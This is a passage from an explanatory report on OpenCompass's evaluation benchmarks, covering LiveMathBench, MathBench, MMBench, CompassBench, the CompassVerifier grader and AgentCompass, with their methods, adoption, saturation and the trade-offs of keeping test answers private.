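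The criticism fits OpenCompass's older methods better than its current ones. LiveMathBench already used an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B. On 15 February 2025, OpenCompass added a general-purpose LLM judge to its software and a mathematical verifier, which checks whether two expressions are equal even if they look different. On 1 April, it added a way to run graders in sequence.

When a judge sees only the answers that a rule has rejected, it can accept correct answers written in an unusual format, which directly addresses the *MathEval* criticism. But it cannot catch wrong answers that the rule has accepted. The team has since also trained CompassVerifier, a model specifically for checking answers.

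Judges also make mistakes. Liu, Liu and colleagues compared their judge with GPT-4o on 300 answers from each of five models, and the two agreed on 94.0% to 98.7% of them. Both judges are language models and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't establish how accurate they are.

G-Pass@k magnifies these mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejected 2% of correct answers at random, a perfect model would have all 16 answers accepted only about 72% of the time. Some of the instability in the strictest column may therefore come from grading errors.

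According to *GPassK* (2024), OpenCompass' guide to running LiveMathBench, users who do not specify a judge model get a rule-based grader that may work only for numerical answers. The original judge model needed at least four high-end graphics processors, so the team released a smaller one in January 2025.

### Uptake

MathBench has had modest uptake. Its GitHub project had 67 stars in August 2024, a few months after release, according to a copy of the project's introductory page, OpenCompass' *MathBench* (2024). Later benchmark papers mention it, but these mentions don't show that anyone ran it. Zhou and colleagues describe it among earlier tests, *INTEGRALBENCH* (2025) lists it in its references, and *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) appears to cite it as "The Math".

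*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) traces the growing difficulty of mathematics tests from GSM8K to the research-level FrontierMath without mentioning MathBench. Liu, Chen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no comprehensive mathematics benchmark, although MathBench had appeared a year earlier with a similar aim.

There is better evidence that outsiders run LiveMathBench. Wizwand, a website that gathers scores from research papers, has eight entries for it, several for the second version, v202505, which OpenCompass released in June 2025. The entries report plain accuracy or averages over a few attempts, and none uses G-Pass@k. Researchers seem to have adopted the problems more readily than that measure. One likely reason is the number of answers it requires, since 48 answers to each of the 238 questions in the first version come to 11,424 per model.

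The team has made the measure easier to adopt by publishing code for Lighteval, Hugging Face's evaluation software. Because the team wrote that code itself, it is weak evidence of outside demand.

### Have current models outgrown the two benchmarks?

Neither benchmark appears to have a public score for any leading model of late 2026, so the answer has to come from older results and other tests.

MathBench is very probably saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart. By mid-2024, the open model Qwen2-72B had averaged 88.8 on theory and 67.0 on application. Newer tests are much harder. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 75.8 and 66.1 on two sets of advanced proofs. A model that can write such proofs should have little trouble with multiple-choice questions at college level or below.

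The case is less clear for LiveMathBench. On the first version, o3-mini scored 84.7 with single answers, which leaves newer models little room to improve. Requiring 16 correct answers left more room, especially on the hard subset. The best scores that Wizwand lists for v202505 are below 40%, but its entries do not name the models, and many papers that report such scores test small experimental models.

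The team promised to keep adding new problems, but the project's news log lists no version after v202505. That version's problems are at least 18 months old, so current models may have been trained on them.

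## What other benchmarks has the team made, and which are widely used?

MMBench, which tests models that handle images, is the only one of the team's other benchmarks with clear evidence of wide use. Several companies included MMBench scores in their model reports from 2025 and 2026. The rest test skills as different as legal knowledge and operating a phone, and there are few signs of their adoption.

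The star counts in the table are from June 2026 and come from Good First Issue's *open-compass repositories*, an index of the team's GitHub projects. For comparison, the OpenCompass software has more than 7,000 stars. A dash marks missing information, so a benchmark with a dash may still be used.

| Benchmark | What it tests | First release | Venue | Sign of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | Understanding images | July 2023 | ECCV 2024 | Scores in other developers' model reports |
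| LawBench | Chinese law | 2023 | EMNLP 2024 | — |
| BotChat | Humanlike conversation over many turns | 2023 | Findings of NAACL 2024 | — |
| T-Eval | Tool use, step by step | 2023 | ACL 2024 | Sample tasks for the team's own CompassBench |
| CIBench | Working with a code interpreter | 2024 | — | Sample tasks for the team's own CompassBench |
| DevBench | Software development | 2024 | — | — |
| CriticBench | Critiquing answers | 2024 | NeurIPS 2024, as CriticEval | — |
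| ANAH | Marking false statements in models' answers | 2024 | ACL 2024 | 65 stars, shared with two later projects |
| Creation-MMBench | Creative tasks based on images | 2025 | — | — |
| MMBench-GUI | Operating apps on computers and phones | 2025 | — | 111 stars |
| ATLAS | Advanced science problems | 2025 | — | — |

Creation-MMBench and ATLAS also have their own pages on Hugging Face, beside the team's *Open VLM Leaderboard*, but the team runs those pages itself.

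The team made most of these benchmarks with university researchers, including LawBench with Nanjing University, T-Eval with the University of Science and Technology of China, and CriticBench with the Beijing Institute of Technology.

Some of the names are easy to confuse. In February 2024, the team and a group at Tsinghua University each released a different benchmark called CriticBench. Another DevBench, from Stanford University, compares how models and children learn language. Many other projects are also called ATLAS, including a particle detector at CERN. MMBench-GUI and Creation-MMBench are separate tests from MMBench, so their scores are not comparable with MMBench scores.

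### MMBench

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) tests image models with multiple-choice questions. Many other tests at the time accepted only an exact match, so "bicycle" was marked wrong if the expected answer was "bike". Others relied on people to compare answers, which was expensive and hard to repeat. Liu, Duan and colleagues were from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Nanyang Technological University, the National University of Singapore, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University.

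The April 2024 revision has 3,217 questions on 20 abilities, with at least 125 for each. For example, a question on spatial relationships might show a kitchen and ask which side of the sink the kettle is on. For the Chinese edition, GPT-4 translated the questions and people checked the translations.

A model can answer some questions about images without seeing the image, for example by guessing that a ripe banana is yellow. The researchers therefore gave every question to several language models as text only. If more than half of the models answered correctly, a person reviewed the question and removed it if it was unsuitable. The researchers also reviewed questions that every image model got wrong, in case the answer key had an error. On the finished test, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.9% without the images.

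Many models answered with a sentence instead of the required letter. When simple rules could not identify the chosen option, GPT-4 matched the sentence to an option. On a sample of about 420 such answers, GPT-4 agreed with human readers 91.5% of the time. This step raised VisualGLM-6B's score by 23.2 points, because the model had often given the right answer in the wrong format.

CircularEval, the option-reordering method later used in MathBench, lowered GPT-4V's score by 10.8 points, to 74.3%. OpenFlamingo v2's score fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, so most of its original score probably came from guessing or from favouring certain answer letters.

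InternLM-XComposer2 scored highest on the 2024 test set, with 78.1%, ahead of Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4V. Both the model and the test come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the ranking needed outside confirmation.

Model reports now routinely include MMBench scores. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists scores of 89.5 in English and 89.4 in Chinese for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) uses MMBench as one of ten tests of a robot-control model. For the *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026), the developers of a short-video model submitted its answers to MMBench's official leaderboard. Researchers also still cite the MMBench paper, as in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (November 2026).

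These reports do not all use the same MMBench. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scores 87.0 in the technical report but 88.9 on Qwen's page for a later model, and that page specifies the English development set of version 1.1. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the benchmark's size as 2,948 questions, while *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* gives it as 4,329. The second figure is larger than the whole revised benchmark and probably includes reordered copies of the same questions.

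MMBench is also close to saturation. On the English development set, Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 89.4. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF*, a page that reproduces Qwen's results for a later model, gives 88.3 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 90.9 for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 92.8 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. MMBench is therefore little help in choosing between strong models, since Qwen3.5-4B outscores Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the leading commercial models of late 2025.

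### CompassBench and the cost of secrecy

MMBench's development set, about 40% of the questions, has public answers. For the other 60%, the questions are public, but the team keeps the answers private and scores submissions on its own server.

CompassBench, the team's own leaderboard test, is less open. Its scoring rules and sample data are public, but OpenCompass says the real mathematics and agent questions differ from the samples. The team's introduction still describes the August 2024 edition, which covers language, reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code, instruction following and agents.

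Knowledge, mathematics and agent tasks have definite answers, which software checks. If a reply doesn't follow the required format and the software can't find the answer, it counts as wrong. For language, reasoning and instruction following, an LLM judge uses a checklist for each question to compare the model's reply with a reference reply, and chooses one of five verdicts from much better to much worse. Code tasks use both methods.

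Keeping questions private limits leakage into training data, the same risk that led the team to choose recent problems for LiveMathBench. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the test properly. They can use the published material to criticise the judge's instructions and see what kinds of question to expect, but they can't find mistakes in a hidden answer key, notice an ambiguous question or repeat the test to confirm a score. They also have to trust that the laboratory's model developers never see the questions, since the laboratory's own models compete on the leaderboard.

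A private test that never changes also becomes a little less private each time the team uses it on a commercial model, because the team normally has to send the questions to the company's servers.

MMBench's test set is a reasonable compromise: its questions are public, so anyone can check them for flaws, but its answers are withheld, so developers can't simply copy them into training data. A determined developer could still write answers to the questions and train on those. Scoring also depends on the team's server, which may be why Qwen's recent figures are for the development set. Anyone can score that set on their own computer, but its answers have been public for years, so some of the high scores may reflect leakage into training data.

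### CompassVerifier and its benchmark for graders

An answer key is only useful if the grader applies it correctly. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models trained to decide whether an answer agrees with the key. The paper was joint work with the University of Macau and appeared at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. The project had a modest 63 stars on GitHub in a copy of the team's page from about March 2026 (OpenCompass, *open compass*).

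Checking a model's answer can be difficult even when the answer is a number. If a question asks for 6/8 in its simplest form and a model answers "6/8", a program that only checks whether two numbers are equal would accept the answer, because 6/8 equals 3/4, even though the model has not simplified the fraction.

To measure how well graders handle such cases, the researchers built VerifierBench. (VerifyBench is a different benchmark, by another group.) They began with more than 1.3 million answers from 53 models and filtered them in three steps:

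1. Three Qwen2.5 models judged each answer. If they all agreed, the researchers discarded it as too easy.
2. DeepSeek-V3 judged the remaining answers several times, with different prompts. Answers on which its verdicts agreed became training material for CompassVerifier.
3. People labelled about 5,000 of the answers that were still in dispute. After removing near-duplicates and unsuitable questions, the researchers kept 2,817.

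The final set has 1,092 correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid answers. An answer is invalid if, for example, the model's output breaks off or the question's answer key is wrong. The wrong keys came from well-known public benchmarks, which suggests that such errors could go unnoticed for a long time in a private test, which fewer people read.

The table shows how often selected graders were right, in percent. The last column is for the hard part of VerifyBench.

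| Grader | VerifierBench | VerifyBench, hard part |
|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8 | 89.7 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 85.0 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1 | — |
| xVerify-8B | 80.8 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.6 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9 | 65.4 |

The researchers had removed the easy cases, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary grading. A grader that rejected every answer in VerifierBench would be correct about 61% of the time.

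CompassVerifier also had an advantage on VerifierBench. Its training data came from the same collection, and the researchers had used mistakes they found there to improve the model. The filtering selected cases that were difficult for Qwen and DeepSeek models. The other group's test is therefore better evidence. CompassVerifier-32B came first on that test too, but its lead over DeepSeek-V3 was 7.9 points, down from 11.7 on VerifierBench.

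Developers can also use a grader during training to reward a model for correct answers. The researchers tried this with the small model Qwen3-4B-Base, which initially averaged 2.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest. Training raised its score to 8.9% with a rule-based grader and 21.2% with CompassVerifier-7B. Training with the general-purpose Qwen3-14B as the grader raised it to 19.8%, so most of the advantage over the rule-based grader came from using a language model.

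### Does the team use its own benchmarks?

For images, the team's Open VLM Leaderboard averages eight benchmarks by default, including the team's own MMBench. For text and agents, the team now relies mainly on other people's tests.

The team's technical report of May 2026, *OpenCompass*, has a section on the datasets that the software supports. The section gives RULER and LongBench as examples for long texts, and MATH and competition problems such as those from AIME as examples for mathematics. It mentions neither NeedleBench nor the team's two mathematics benchmarks, although several of the people who made them are among the report's authors.

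The section lists only a selection of benchmarks. MMBench is absent because the OpenCompass software handles only text, and the team tests image models with a separate program, VLMEvalKit.

The report's results table also contains only tests made outside the team: IFEval for following instructions, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond for difficult academic questions, MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, AIME 2025 for mathematics, and LiveCodeBench for programming. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview has the highest average, 81.32.

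The team hosts a copy of the AIME 2025 problems but did not write them. A typing error in that copy would affect everyone who uses it, including people who run the test through EvalScope. The team also hosts a package of SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems by outside researchers, and loads that package when it runs the test.

*AgentCompass* (2026) describes the team's system for testing AI agents. As of July 2026, the system had more than 20 built-in benchmarks. They included several versions of SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix problems in real software, but not the team's own T-Eval, CIBench or MMBench-GUI.

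Two of the built-in benchmarks, SGI-Bench and ResearchClawBench, were very probably made by others in the laboratory. Their first author, Wanghan Xu, also worked on the laboratory's model Intern-S1-Pro but is not an author of *AgentCompass*. A third, GDPVal-AC, is the team's variant of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. In the team's version, an AI agent compares each result with one by Claude Opus 4.8. The paper's main experiments use eight other tests.

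The team probably chose the tests in the results tables because others had already published scores on them, while its own agent benchmarks have few or no such scores. *AgentCompass* compares its results with official ones from model developers and benchmark makers. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 15.0 points above its official result on SWE-bench Pro with one harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual with one harness and 63.0 with another.

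Age explains less. The dataset section in *OpenCompass* includes HellaSwag, from 2019, and MMLU, from 2020, both older than any of the team's benchmarks.

The report may leave out MathBench because of saturation, but it does include other saturated tests. Fifteen models in the results table score above 90 on AIME 2025. The report also leaves out NeedleBench's family-tree task, which was still difficult for strong reasoning models in 2025.

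The team's priorities have probably changed as well. Its projects since 2025 include graders, a system for running agents, and benchmarks for science, creative tasks and screen control. This would explain why the older text benchmarks get less attention, but not why *AgentCompass* omits MMBench-GUI, a 2025 test of agents. The team has not published its reasons for these choices.
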